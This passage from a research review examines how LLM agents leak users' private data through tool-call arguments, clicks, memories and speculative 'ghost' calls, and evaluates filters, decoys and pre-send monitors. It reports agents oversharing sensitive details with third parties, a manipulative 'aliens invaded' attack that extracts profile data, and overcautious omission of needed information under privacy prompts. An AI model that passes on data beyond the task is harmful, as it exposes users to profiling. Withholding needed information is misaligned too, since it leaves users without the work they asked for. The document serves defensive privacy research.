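| Tasks that leaked | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 58.8% | 53.9% |

Privacy instructions can also make a model too cautious. Claude Opus 4.7 left out information the task needed in 10.8% of cases with the ordinary prompt and 16.5% with the privacy prompt. This doesn't happen with every model, as GPT-5.5 left out needed information in about 18% of cases with either prompt.

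### Possible causes

Ignorance of privacy norms doesn't fully explain why agents put too much into call arguments. PrivacyLens, a 2024 benchmark, asked models what was acceptable to share, then had them write the final message or post after a simulated series of tool calls. AgentDAM, from 2025, tested whether agents browsing the web used private data that their tasks didn't require. *SPILLAGE* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) summarises this work as showing that agents failed to protect privacy in practice even though they answered questions about it correctly.

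Models' behaviour still seems to differ from their stated judgments. Wang and Zhang had GPT-5.4 list the facts an agent had read, then check before each message was sent whether the task required the facts in it. When GPT-5.4 was also the agent under test, its leak rate fell from 33.4% to 20.5%, so the same model could evidently recognise many of the leaks it would otherwise have caused. Wang and Zhang can't say which part of the procedure helped, but just telling the agent to be careful helped less.

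Li and Xu blame training that rewards models for being helpful, though they didn't test this. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing it in *Privacy Collapse*. They created 3,000 requests to an office assistant and wrote two equally useful answers to each. In one answer, the assistant used whatever emails and files it considered relevant, while in the other it asked the user before looking at them. Neither set of answers contained a privacy violation.

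Goel and colleagues then trained copies of six older models on one set or the other. Training on the first set lowered the models' accuracy on PrivacyLens by an average of 70.2% relative to their starting accuracy, while training on the second changed it by less than 1.5%. Training on customer-support conversations lowered accuracy by 17% to 19%, and training on mathematics problems had almost no effect. So models that learn to use information freely in an office where that is fine can carry the habit into situations where it isn't. However, these models were trained to imitate examples rather than rewarded for finishing tasks, and the experiment doesn't show how commercial models acquired the habit.

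Training can also reduce leaks. Tamber and colleagues rewarded small models for responses that matched people's judgements about what to share and what to include. Their best model, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, leaked in 28.6% of cases after training, down from 56.1%. It still left out necessary information in about half of cases, but this was about as often as before, so the drop in leaks didn't come from saying less.

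Another proposed cause is that extra detail seldom makes a call fail, while leaving out needed detail can. A weather service returns the same forecast for a full address as for a city. When Li and Xu trimmed the arguments in 20 test scenarios, the tools gave equivalent results in 16. The other four failed because the trimming had removed addresses that a map tool needed.

Guo and colleagues designed their tasks so that an agent could complete them without any of the protected information. The agents completed 93.8% to 99.3% of them, including many in which they leaked. A training reward that depended only on completion would therefore not penalize leaks. This could plausibly explain why training doesn't remove the habit, but none of these studies varied the reward to test that explanation.

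Models may also not know how little information a task needs. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) removed as many private details as possible from prompts people had written to chatbots. They started with the most heavily censored version of each prompt and restored details step by step until the answer was acceptable. For open-ended prompts, GPT-5 didn't need 85.7% of the private details, and needed only a vaguer description of another 8.6%.

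Zhou and colleagues then asked models to predict which details they didn't need. The models did poorly and tended to make details vaguer when they could have dropped them. The experiment used prompts to a model rather than tool calls, but the problem is probably harder with a tool, because its schema may accept more detail than the tool uses.

Agents seem to decide whether to share a detail by how secret it looks. In Guo and colleagues' tests, agents leaked personal preferences 84.7% of the time, booking details 76.5% and credit-card information only 17.1%. A credit-card number is easy to recognise as private in any setting, but to leave out a hotel booking, the agent has to work out that this particular recipient has no use for it.

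### What an agent reveals by clicking

Agents that use websites disclose information through what they click as well as what they type. Roh and colleagues call these two channels behaviour and content. They also distinguish explicit disclosure, where the private fact itself appears, from implicit disclosure, where an observer can infer it. Their running example is a recently divorced person shopping for glucose test strips.

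| | Content | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Searching for test strips "for recently divorced women" | Clicking a filter labelled "Recently Divorced" |
| Implicit | Searching for "blood glucose for single mom" | Scrolling through party supplies for single mothers |

A program that checks only typed text would miss everything in the right-hand column, and one that searches only for the word "divorced" would miss the bottom row.

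To see how often each kind occurs, Roh and colleagues wrote 180 shopping tasks for the live Amazon and eBay websites. Each prompt mixed details that mattered for the purchase with details that didn't. Two agent frameworks, Browser-Use and AutoGen, attempted every task with GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini, for 1,080 runs in total. Oversharing occurred in every combination. With GPT-4o and Browser-Use on Amazon, the researchers counted 905 explicit disclosures through behaviour and 182 through typed text. Their headline claim that agents leak five times as much through behaviour as through text comes from these counts. On eBay, the same model and framework produced 28 disclosures through behaviour and 58 through text, so the ratio depends heavily on the site.

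The counts also depend on a strict standard for what is irrelevant. One shopper says "I really want test strips with Bluetooth connectivity" and then asks for cheap strips that fit standard meters. If the agent searches for Bluetooth strips, Roh and colleagues count this as oversharing, though the shopper might think the agent was following their request. The model that did the counting could also see the agent's stated next goal, which a website can't see.

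Roh and colleagues also tried a privacy instruction in a preliminary test with 13 shoppers. When they told the agent not to use irrelevant information, oversharing rose from 58.9 to 86.0 disclosures per 100 actions. They suspect that mentioning irrelevant details drew the model's attention to those details. Thirteen shoppers are too few to conclude that privacy instructions generally increase oversharing, especially since such instructions reduced leaks in the larger studies.

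Agents can avoid oversharing even when the prompt is cluttered. The researchers also gave ten such prompts to three commercial products. Brave's AI browsing feature and ChatGPT Atlas made short, relevant searches and revealed nothing unnecessary. Perplexity's Comet pasted large parts of the user's text into search boxes. In one case it entered a whole forwarded email, including a history of childhood abuse, into a directory of therapists.

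### Memories that reach an email

An agent's context can include things the user said weeks earlier, because many products remember past conversations. For *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) invented two people with about 83 personal attributes each and gave the details to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in scripted conversations. They then checked what each product had kept and whether that information could leak.

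The email test covered only Gemini, because the other products didn't send emails on their own during the experiments. The researchers counted an attribute as leaked if it appeared in the received email but nowhere in the current conversation, so it could only have come from memory. The leak rate was 31.9%, and 59 attributes (71%) leaked at least once, including a home address, a mother's maiden name and medical details of a miscarriage. Only 10% of identifiers leaked.

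This proof of concept shows that an agent can send an outside recipient something that the user never mentioned in connection with the task. It does not measure how often Gemini adds old secrets to ordinary emails. Jarin and colleagues planted the memories with pasted text containing cues such as "remember", and they allowed adversarial prompts to trigger the disclosure, so this is not a clean case of oversharing without an attacker.

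Users can't easily check what might leak this way. When the fictional people had mentioned their details without any cue to remember them, asking about each attribute separately revealed, on average, 21.2 percentage points more of these details than the products' visible memory lists did. Gemini's and Copilot's lists showed none of these details.

### Is the extra detail worth it?

When Roh and colleagues removed the irrelevant details from the prompts before the agents started, task success rose by up to 17.9 percentage points, reaching 100%. This counts against one possible explanation for why agents share so much, which is that rich context makes tools more useful and users accept the exchange. The result challenges only the claim about usefulness.

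That figure is the best of 12 combinations of website, prompt style and framework. Each combination had at most 30 shoppers, so the gain amounts to about five more completed tasks. Browser-Use improved by 6.7 to 10.7 points in four other combinations and got worse by 3.3 points in one. AutoGen gained 7.4 points in one combination and hardly changed in the rest. In Browser-Use, the model also judged its own success.

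The improvement may have little to do with privacy. The shopper with diabetes wanted cheap strips in bulk but also liked premium brands and sleek packaging, and removing the latter preferences makes the task easier. The result is good evidence that unnecessary details can confuse an agent. Zhou and colleagues also found that GPT-5 could answer well without most private details, and both findings undermine the idea that more context always helps.

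Other personal details do help. One of Roh and colleagues' shoppers needed protein powder that was halal, lactose-free and nut-free. Searching for it reveals something about the shopper's religion and health, but a vaguer search would return products the shopper can't eat.

*HEAMS* (2026), an evaluation of memory systems for agents, measures how memory affects both helpfulness and leakage. Without any memory of the user, the agent gave a helpful response in 33.9% of 729 tasks and leaked 1.2% of the facts it should have withheld. With the memories in its context, it was helpful in 94.7% of tasks but leaked 50.8% of those facts. The share of responses that were both helpful and free of leaks fell from 33.2% to 29.1%. A system that recalled memories only when it judged them necessary raised this share to 46.0%, although it was helpful less often than the agent with the memories in its context.

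Agents need personal information to be useful, but they can often use it without passing it on. For example, an agent can request a full day's forecast and pick out the hour the user needs, without telling the weather tool which hour that is.

There is less evidence on whether users accept the exchange. Someone who connects an agent to their inbox has presumably agreed to let the agent read it, but not necessarily to let a weather company learn about their heart health. They may never see the call arguments that disclose this information, which makes it hard for them to know there is an exchange to accept.

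The closest evidence comes from Tamber and colleagues, who paid 599 people to judge agents' responses in fictional scenarios. In the training data, 57.6% of the judgments were that a response leaked something sensitive, though the researchers had deliberately picked scenarios where agents leak. The participants weren't judging their own agents or giving up any convenience themselves. They also disagreed with each other about a fifth of the time, so an agent that followed the majority's idea of privacy would still share too much for some users and too little for others.

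## Checking and rewriting arguments before they are sent

Privacy instructions fail to prevent many leaks, so researchers have also built filters that check each call after the model writes it and before the provider receives it. A filter can let the call through, block it, change its arguments or ask the user about them.

### Limiting what the agent can see

An older design limits the private data the agent receives. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024) divides the work between two language models. A "minimiser" reads the user's task and full profile and picks out the facts the task needs. A separate conversation model, given only those facts, then deals with the outside party. When booking a restaurant, it might have the user's name, phone number and allergies but not their medications.

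The minimiser finishes before the outside party has written anything, so a malicious message can't affect its choice. Bagdasarian and colleagues tested this with made-up profiles of 26 facts each. One of their attacks on a restaurant booking claimed that aliens had invaded and the agent should reveal everything to help save the Earth. A Gemini Ultra agent given the whole profile normally protected 94% of the data it should have withheld, but only 45% when attacked with a single question. With the minimiser, it protected 97%. If an honest outsider needs something the minimiser held back, the agent passes the question to the user.

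This design wouldn't help with the weather call, because the conversation model has to read the user's request, which contains the cancer centre's name. Keeping the name from the weather company requires checking the call itself.

### Scoring and rewriting a call

Li and Xu's filter, ToolMinimize, puts each call through four stages: classify, score, analyse and rewrite.

In the classification stage, the filter searches the arguments for ten categories of private data, each with a sensitivity score from 1 to 4. Health, financial details and direct identifiers such as email addresses score 4, locations and family relationships score 3, and habits and schedules score 2. The filter mostly searches with fixed text patterns. It also has a list of sensitive facilities, because an ordinary detector wouldn't flag "Memorial Sloan Kettering" as personal data.

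The scoring stage adds up a privacy cost over every item p that the filter found:

cost = Σₚ S(p) × E × N(p)

S is the item's sensitivity. E is the exposure, which depends on who runs the tool: 0.2 for a tool on the user's device, 0.5 for a remote tool run by the same provider as the agent, 0.8 for a third party with a data-processing contract and 1.0 for a third party without one. N is 0 if the tool needs the item and 1 if it doesn't.

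The weather call contains the cancer centre's name (4), street address (3) and ZIP code (3). E is 1 because the weather company has no contract, and N is 1 because it needs only a city, so the score is 4 + 3 + 3 = 10. If the filter replaces the location with "New York, NY", the call contains only a city, which the tool needs, so N and the score are both 0. The original three items would score 8 if sent to a contracted company and 2 if sent to a tool on the user's own device.

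Li and Xu intend the score for ranking filters, and the ranking stayed the same when they varied the weights in 110 ways. A score of 10 doesn't measure how much the weather company learned. The formula counts both the building's name and its street address, even though a provider that has one can look up the other. It also ignores combinations that reveal more than their parts, such as a person's name and an illness.

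ToolMinimize's analysis stage decides which fields are necessary by looking for a note in the schema that states the minimum data the tool needs, such as a city. Most schemas have no such note. For those, it treats required fields as necessary and optional ones as unnecessary, with special rules for common tools such as weather and calendars. A provider that wants more data could mark every field as necessary. ToolMinimize flags schemas marked this way, but leaving one field unmarked would presumably avoid the flag.

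The rewriting stage has four operations, each of which can spoil some calls:

| Operation | Example | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | Delete an optional notes field | The restaurant never hears about a nut allergy |
| Generalise | Replace a street address with a city | A map tool can't give directions |
| Substitute | Replace the user's email with user@example.com | The booking confirmation never arrives |
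| Truncate | Shorten a nine-digit ZIP code to five digits | The remaining area may still be small |

Substitution works better when the tool only processes text. Zhou and colleagues replaced private details in prompts with placeholders such as [NAME1], then put the originals back into the model's answer. An agent could do the same with a translation tool, which can translate a letter without the writer's name.

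### How much ToolMinimize removes

Li and Xu ran the filter on 307 tool calls from three models. It lowered the privacy cost by 81.2% for Llama-3.3-70B, 90.0% for GPT-4o and 92.0% for Claude Sonnet. It lowered the cost by 79.0% on 25 schemas from public MCP servers, none of which stated a minimum. The filter typically added less than two milliseconds to a call.

These percentages cover only the private data that the filter detected. For direct identifiers, its recall was 0.435, so it missed more than half of them. Suppose a call contains two unnecessary phone numbers and the filter finds and removes one. The measured leakage falls from 4 to 0, a reduction of 100%, but the provider still receives the other number. Adding a language-processing component that recognises names raised recall to 0.739 and took another 26 milliseconds, which seems well worth the delay.

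Free text is also difficult to filter. An email tool needs the message body, so the basic filter treats everything in it as necessary, including a remark about a recent job loss. Li and Xu added an optional step in which GPT-4o judges whether each private detail is essential to the task. This raised the reductions on live calls to between 85.1% and 95.6% and added about 0.8 seconds per call. However, Zhou and colleagues found that models are poor at predicting which details they need, so this step probably makes mistakes too.

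Li and Xu report 100% task validity for the live calls, meaning that the rewritten arguments still fit the schema and kept the information the researchers had marked as necessary. The figure doesn't measure whether the tasks succeeded, and 4 of 20 rewritten scenarios failed when the researchers ran them. On 50 scenarios that didn't use the researchers' own annotations, the privacy cost fell by 89.1%, but only 60% of the scenarios still had valid arguments. The filter also altered 2 of 20 harmless scenarios.

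Rewriting still looks much better than blocking whole calls. When Li and Xu tried a filter that refused to send any critical private data to third parties, only 3% of their scenarios still worked. The filter would have blocked the weather call, even though the user only wanted a forecast for New York.

### Keep, ask or hide

ArguShield, the system by Fu and Fu, applies the three checks described earlier (source, task and recipient) to each value in a call, then uses fixed rules to handle the value. It removes a value that has no reliable source, conflicts with the task or should not go to the recipient. It sends a value without asking the user only if the value passes all three checks. It holds all remaining values until the user approves them.

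In a hotel booking, for example, the agent can send the dates the user just typed, but it needs approval to send a phone number from a stored profile, even though the number might help the hotel. ArguShield also logs each decision, so a developer can find out later why a value left the system.

Unlike ToolMinimize, ArguShield cannot shorten a value. The cancer centre's address is a single value in the weather call, so ArguShield must send the whole address, hold it, or remove it and leave the tool without a location. The two methods would complement each other, but neither research team tested them together.

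Fu and Fu tested their filter on ArgPrivBench, a set of 120 synthetic tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare. Half are standard, and half are high-risk, with stricter limits on what each recipient may get. The table gives averages over the four models tested, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.7-Code and Qwen3.7-Plus. "Unauthorised release" is the share of values that needed approval or removal but were sent without either.

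| Protection | Unauthorised release, standard | Unauthorised release, high-risk | Task success, standard | Task success, high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Privacy prompt only | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| ArguShield, user approves everything | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| ArguShield, user refuses everything | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

With the privacy prompt, each model leaked no more than it did with ArguShield, but task success fell to between 0.48 and 0.87, depending on the model and the type of task. The models probably withheld values that the tools needed.

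ArguShield's main results assume that the user approves every value the task needs, an advantage the prompt didn't have. But even when a simulated user refused every request, task success fell by only about four percentage points and stayed well above the prompt's.

The user's choice matters more for privacy. Values the user approves don't count as unauthorised releases, and the user who approved everything let through about 19% of all the values in the calls. Most of these values can't have been essential, since refusing them caused so few tasks to fail. A person who clicks "yes" without reading would therefore disclose a good deal that the 0.09 figure for unauthorised releases doesn't include.

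The remaining silent releases were mostly of less serious data. In standard tasks, ArguShield wrongly released 2% of the medical, financial and similarly serious values, but 55% of the preferences, schedules and contextual details. Each of these details may be harmless alone, but they can be useful clues for a provider that builds profiles, as with the travel times and products in Duan and colleagues' traces.

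Fu and Fu then tried the same rules outside their benchmark. In the 26 scenarios based on public MCP servers, the unprotected agent had leaked in 24, and ArguShield cut this to one without loss of task success. On 123 tasks from AgentDAM, the benchmark for web agents, the number with a leak dropped from 98 to 25, while task success fell from 96.7% to 93.5%. The AgentDAM result is probably the better guide to how the filter would do elsewhere, because other researchers wrote those tasks, while Fu and Fu wrote the MCP scenarios themselves.

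### Will users read the requests?

ArguShield held about one value in five for approval. At that rate, a user would get about two questions for a call with ten values, and about twenty for a request that triggered ten such calls. Someone booking a trip might reasonably stop reading the questions after the first few.

People also miss leaks when they have only one text to check. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, had 300 people write a message or post in a fictional situation, then compare it with an agent's version that contained sensitive information. In one scenario, the agent told a friend about another job candidate's traumatic experience. Forty-eight percent of participants preferred the agent's version or liked both equally. By participants' own later ratings, the rate of harmful disclosure was 15.7% in their drafts. It would have risen to 38.4%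 if those who preferred the agent's version had sent it, and to 55.0% if those who liked both had sent it too.

The survey didn't mention privacy until after the participants had chosen, and many chose based on tone or wording. ArguShield's requests concern particular values, which should make a leak easier to notice. But Fu and Fu only simulated the answers, so there is no evidence yet on how real users would respond.

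Evidence from coding agents suggests that permission prompts are a weak safeguard. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of them. Most of those commands are probably safe, so Anthropic ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers were each shown one clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

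Anthropic published these figures to promote an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands, and results for dangerous commands may not apply to disclosures such as a phone number. But the drop over a session is consistent with fatigue. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, also warns that commercial agents' reliance on user approval creates a high risk that people will ignore warnings or grant too much access.

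People pay attention to some requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A filter might therefore do better to ask one question about the whole task, such as whether the hotel may have the user's contact details, than to ask about each value separately. Fu and Fu's results also suggest that fewer questions would be enough. When their simulated user approved at most one held value, task success was the same as with unlimited approvals, and about 41% fewer held values were sent.

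### Values that are both necessary and revealing

Even a perfect filter would have to send the taxi company the oncology entrance, and with it a strong hint about the passenger's health.

Duan and colleagues' experiment suggests how much such values reveal. They instructed the model that wrote their tasks to leave out identifiers and unrelated sensitive information, so the users had less to overshare than in most of the other tests. The attacker still did about eight percentage points better than blind guessing. The agents may have added some unnecessary detail to those calls, and nobody has run a filter over them, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain after filtering.

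A filter that checks one call at a time can also miss facts that only several calls together reveal. To address this, Gurung and colleagues trained their research agent to write less revealing searches by penalizing those that a classifier judged revealing, either alone or in combination with earlier ones. The share of tasks with a leak fell from 34.0% to 6.5%, while the agent's accuracy rose from 48.7% to 58.1%. So a detail that looks necessary in one search may be avoidable if the agent looks for the answer another way. Privacy instructions had inconsistent effects on the models in the same study.

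Yao and colleagues propose homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on encrypted arguments and return an encrypted result without decrypting either. The provider would have to rebuild its tool to support this, and the choice of tool would still be visible. It also wouldn't work for a taxi service, because the driver needs to know the destination.

### Hiding the real request among decoys

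If the agent has to send a revealing value, it can try to make that value less informative by sending false ones too. Yao and colleagues suggest that when a user asks about HIV medication, the agent could also request a popular-science article on HIV, so that the provider might take the user for a medical professional. They didn't test this, and the user's log would still contain many references to HIV.

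The idea of hiding real queries among generated ones comes from web search. *TrackMeNot* (2011) describes a browser extension that does this, first released in 2006 after AOL disclosed the searches of 650,000 users. In *TrackMeNot-so-good-after-all*, Al-Rfou', Jannen and Patwardhan (2012) found that grouping searches by meaning separated a substantial number of the real ones from the generated ones, although the 2011 version was meant to fix the original's weaknesses. *It wasn't me! Plausible Deniability in Web Search* (2016) cites another attack, which compared new searches with a user's known history and identified 45.3% of TrackMeNot queries and 51.6% of those from GooPIR, a similar tool.

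Decoys are easier to identify when a query is repeated. Suppose an agent asks a map service about the user's clinic and three random addresses. If all four look equally plausible, the provider has a one-in-four chance of guessing the real one. The next week, the agent asks about the clinic and three new addresses. Only the clinic is on both lists, so the provider knows it is the real address. Using the same three decoys every week would prevent this, but the agent would have to remember them and keep them believable for as long as the user's treatment lasted.

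Decoy questions have partly hidden what an agent is researching from an internet provider that sees only which sites the agent visits. Jeong and colleagues had an agent research a false question at the same time as the real one. For a question about helping a friend with depression, the decoy might compare yoga with meditation as a sleep aid. A language model scored the similarity between the provider's guess and the real question at 0.415 without decoys, 0.19 with one decoy and 0.175 with five.

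The decoys protected personal traits much less. The attacker's median score fell by 24% for occupational traits and 8% for demographic ones, and it didn't change for behavioural traits. Each decoy also requires a full extra research run, which adds cost and traffic. A tool provider can read a call's arguments as well as see that the call took place, so it could probably recognise decoys more easily than an internet provider can.

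Some methods put false information in the same request as the real information. *PromptPET* (2026), a system for disguising prompts, leaves important private details unchanged and adds plausible extra ones, because changing the most important details is most likely to spoil the answer. *Distortion Search, A Web Search Privacy Heuristic* (2025) mixes the real search term with unrelated popular ones, as in "Honda, 2014, Barack Obama". A search engine can return something useful for such a query, but a tool with a single destination field can't accept it. Decoys are also unsuitable for tools that act on the world, because the tool would carry out the decoy requests too, for example by booking extra taxis.

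Duan and colleagues list disguised queries among the possible defences against profiling from tool calls, and note that their effectiveness is untested.

### Doing without the call

The agent can avoid the problem if it can answer without the tool. In the heart-food example, a language model could suggest low-salt fish dishes and write a week's diet plan itself. The recipe company would then learn nothing, and the company that runs the model already has the user's conditions from the conversation.

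Jeong and colleagues suggest this for research agents, along with using broad sources such as Wikipedia, where a visit reveals little about the question. Their evidence is indirect. Cutting the sites to a tenth did no harm, but cutting them to 2% lowered the reports' quality score from 8.55 to 7.65. They didn't test reports written entirely from the model's own knowledge, which may be out of date or wrong.

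No local tool can provide tomorrow's weather or drive someone to hospital. A passenger could still hide which department they are visiting by asking the taxi to stop at the main entrance, which three other departments share, and walking the rest of the way. After chemotherapy, many patients would rather reveal the department to the taxi company than walk.

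## Calls sent in advance and never used

An agent can most reliably keep information from a tool's provider by not calling the tool. But to save time, some agents send calls before they know whether they will need them.

An agent normally waits for each result before choosing its next step. Bai, Lv and colleagues (2026) found in *SPORK* that this waiting took 16% to 37% of running time in three tests. With *speculative tool calls*, the software guesses the next call and sends it while the model is still generating its response. If the model then outputs the same call, the result is ready or on its way. Otherwise the software discards the result and continues as usual.

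The guess can come from a smaller, faster model. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) describes a shop's chat agent that guesses a customer wants to return an item and checks whether it is eligible while the customer is still chatting. Across several kinds of task, the system guessed up to 55% of next calls correctly and cut delays by up to 20%. The voice agents in *Speculative Interaction Agents* (Hooper, Kang and colleagues, 2026) can call tools before the user has finished speaking, which made cloud models 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast. If a user names one clinic and then corrects themselves, a provider may already have the name of the first clinic.

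Wrong guesses are common, especially about arguments. When Bai and colleagues had a Qwen model guess its next call at the start of its reasoning, it named the right tool 98.3% of the time on GAIA, a set of research questions, but got the arguments exactly right only 7.6% of the time. SPORK holds back a guess when the model's confidence in the tool's name is low, but it does not check confidence in the arguments. A search engine can therefore receive a query that the model never decides to send.

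Developers can add speculation without access to the model's internals, using a method from *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls* (2025). It is unclear how many commercial agents do so.

### The tenant who asks about a lease

*Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) examines what the discarded calls disclose. In its example, a tenant asks "What's the penalty for breaking my lease early?" Within a quarter of a second, the agent searches the web for "tenant rights lease termination penalty" and "available apartments near me", and asks another service for current personal loan rates. Its answer uses only the first search. The other two calls concern moving and borrowing money, which the tenant never mentioned. They are *ghost tool calls*, which reach an outside observer but play no part in the plan the agent finally follows.

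Let S be all the calls the agent issues, in order, and C the calls it actually uses. Oᵢ(S) is what observer i sees, and Oᵢ(C) is what the same observer would have seen if the agent had sent only C from the start. The extra exposure is everything in the first that is missing from the second:

Δᵢ = Oᵢ(S) \ Oᵢ(C)

| Observer | Sees, O(S) | Would have seen, O(C) | Extra, Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search company | Tenant-law search and apartment search | Tenant-law search | Apartment search |
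| Loan-rate service | Loan-rate request | Nothing | Loan-rate request |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that the ghost calls show a user who is looking for an apartment and pricing loans. Neither company received both calls, so only a gateway could easily link them. The conclusion might also be false, because the tenant may just be curious about the penalty. A ghost call is evidence of the model's prediction about the user, which can still be good evidence about the user because the prediction was based on the user's context.

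Under the minimum-necessary rule, any private value in a ghost call is a leak, because the task turned out not to need the call. When the agent sends the call, nobody can know for certain that it will be unnecessary.

Even a correct guess can add to the exposure, because the provider receives the call earlier than it otherwise would and may notice this if it records times. Speculation can also change what is in a shared cache or how close the user is to a rate limit. If the observer can see these traces, Δ includes them as well as the text of the ghost calls.

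### Discarding a result doesn't recall the request

The paper's first proposition is that nothing the agent's software does after choosing a plan can remove a ghost call from records an observer keeps for itself. This is almost self-evident, but it conflicts with the usual way of making speculation safe. Engineers delay or reverse changes, for example by holding a payment until the model has confirmed it, but they have no control over a search company's log.

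Read-only calls still disclose information. Looking up apartments changes nothing on the server, but the server receives the query. Hooper and colleagues allow early calls to tools that only read, and hold back calls to tools that change something. More recent systems follow the same reasoning. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents*, argue that a wrong read "costs no more than being discarded". That is true for the task, which they set out to protect, but a discarded read still reduces the user's privacy.

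Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SPECMEM*, found another way for guessed calls to expose people. Their system drafts calls by looking up similar past calls. When all users shared one memory, 14% to 68% of the drafts prepared for a user came from someone else's history. If the software sent such a draft early, a provider could receive one person's details in a call made for another. Song and colleagues measured where the drafts came from but did not measure whether any reached a provider. Giving each user a separate memory removes the problem, and it made the drafts only slightly less accurate.

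### What the destination reveals

A call's destination can reveal its subject even if the query is empty. Suppose a company keeps separate document collections for medical leave, immigration and security incidents. An agent that contacts the immigration collection reveals that the employee's question is probably about immigration. Removing personal details from the query would not hide this.

In a test on nine tasks, Mohammadi and colleagues hid parts of the provider's records from a language model and had it try to identify each task's sensitive subject. The model identified all nine subjects from the tool names and arguments, five from the tool names and destinations, and three from the tool names alone.

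Neutral addresses would not help much if the queries stayed the same, because the model needed only the arguments. When neutral addresses replaced all the originals in a 150-task set, the model's success rate went from 11.3% to 12.7%, a difference that could easily be chance.

In the ghost-call tests, a network observer who couldn't read the arguments scored 4%, barely above the 3.3% expected by chance. The tools in these tests had no host names that revealed a subject, so the result doesn't contradict *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, where the agents produced distinctive traffic.

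### How much the guesses add

Mohammadi and colleagues measured the extra leakage by giving each task a hidden label for its sensitive subject, in areas such as health, law and employment. They showed Claude Opus 4.7 what the providers had received and had it pick a label from a list.

In the first experiment, the researchers wrote 30 tasks and fixed the agent's final calls, so that speculation added only ghost calls. In the second, a live model planned the same tasks, choosing both the guesses and the final calls. The third covered 150 tasks with three runs each. The researchers recorded the planner's guesses and replayed the same guesses under every policy, giving 450 paired trials per policy. The table shows the share of labels the adversary recovered.

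| Policy | Fixed plan | Live planner | Paired replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speculation | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.080 |
| Speculation without a guard | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.104 |
| Allow-list of tools | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.104 |
| Read-only tools | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.124 |
| Clean-up afterwards | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.104 |
| Rewriting sensitive arguments | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.029 |
| Local substitutes | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

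The fixed-plan result is the clearest evidence that ghost calls leak, but it is probably a poor estimate of how much they leak in practice. Speculation added 52 percentage points with the fixed plan, about 14 with the live planner and only 2.4 in the replay, where the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.052). The replay's scores were low partly because the adversary had to choose from 150 labels. When it chose between the right label and ten unrelated ones, it was right at least 90% of the time without an effective guard.

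Ghost calls are false requests, like the decoys that some privacy tools send on purpose. But they don't hide the user's real interests as decoys do, because the model chooses them to fit the user.

Rewriting and local substitutes also seem to affect calls the agent goes on to use, not just ghost calls. With the live planner, both leaked far less than an agent that didn't speculate at all, which could not have happened if they changed only ghost calls. If the prototype answers a guess with a local substitute and the agent then needs that call, the prototype keeps the substitute's result and never contacts the real provider. In a separate run on the 150 tasks, agents with local substitutes leaked nothing because they made no provider calls.

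A local substitute can't supply today's loan rates, though. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest contacting the real provider once the agent is sure it needs the call. Used calls would then leak information as usual, but abandoned ones would not.

### Why allow-lists and clean-up failed

An allow-list only controls which tools the agent may use. Web search is on the list, so the agent sends the apartment search unchanged. Cleaning up afterwards removes sensitive text from the agent's own record, but the search company already has a copy.

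The read-only rule had little to block in these experiments, because all five of the prototype's tools looked up information, on the web or in documents, calendars, customer records and email. The tests therefore illustrate the second proposition more than they measure the rule's value for a typical mix of tools. The slightly higher leakage under the rule in the replay may be due to chance, as it was one of eleven comparisons.

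A defense has to act before a call is sent, but that alone is not enough to prevent leakage. When a filter checked free text for personal identifiers before sending, the adversary still recovered 11.8% of the labels in the replay. Such a filter would miss "Available apartments near me" because it contains no name or phone number.

### Three assumptions behind the guarantee

Mohammadi and colleagues propose a monitor that checks every call before it leaves the agent's software. The monitor can allow the call, rewrite it, answer it with a local substitute, hold it until the agent definitely needs it, or block it. In the tenant's case, it could make the apartment search more generic and handle the loan request locally. A set of rules, which the researchers call a *contract*, specifies what each observer may receive.

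Their soundness theorem guarantees that no field the contract forbids an observer to see will enter that observer's Δ. It relies on three assumptions.

| Assumption | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Every call goes through the monitor, and no log, cache or retry queue receives the raw text first | An error-reporting service receives the apartment search before the monitor rewrites it |
| The labels for arguments, destinations and effects are correct | The monitor treats the apartment search as harmless and sends it unchanged |
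| Rewrites and substitutes really remove the forbidden information | The new query still mentions moving, or the substitute contacts an outside service |

Logs are a serious risk to the first assumption. An adversary model that saw only the agent software's own log, with each value cut to 20 characters, recovered 24% of labels on average across the policies, compared with 26% from the providers' full records.

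The prototype doesn't meet the second assumption. The researchers compared its labels with those of Claude Opus 4.7 on 394 calls, and only 31% of the argument labels matched. The prototype had labelled every argument "intent-revealing" without reading it. This cautious labelling may make rewriting look better than it would with a more selective labeller. When the researchers deliberately marked about 20% of sensitive items as public, the adversary recovered 5.8% of labels despite rewriting, compared with 11.6% without a guard.

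Even if all three assumptions hold, the theorem covers only forbidden fields. A provider may still infer something sensitive from several fields the contract allows.

### The cost in speed and task success

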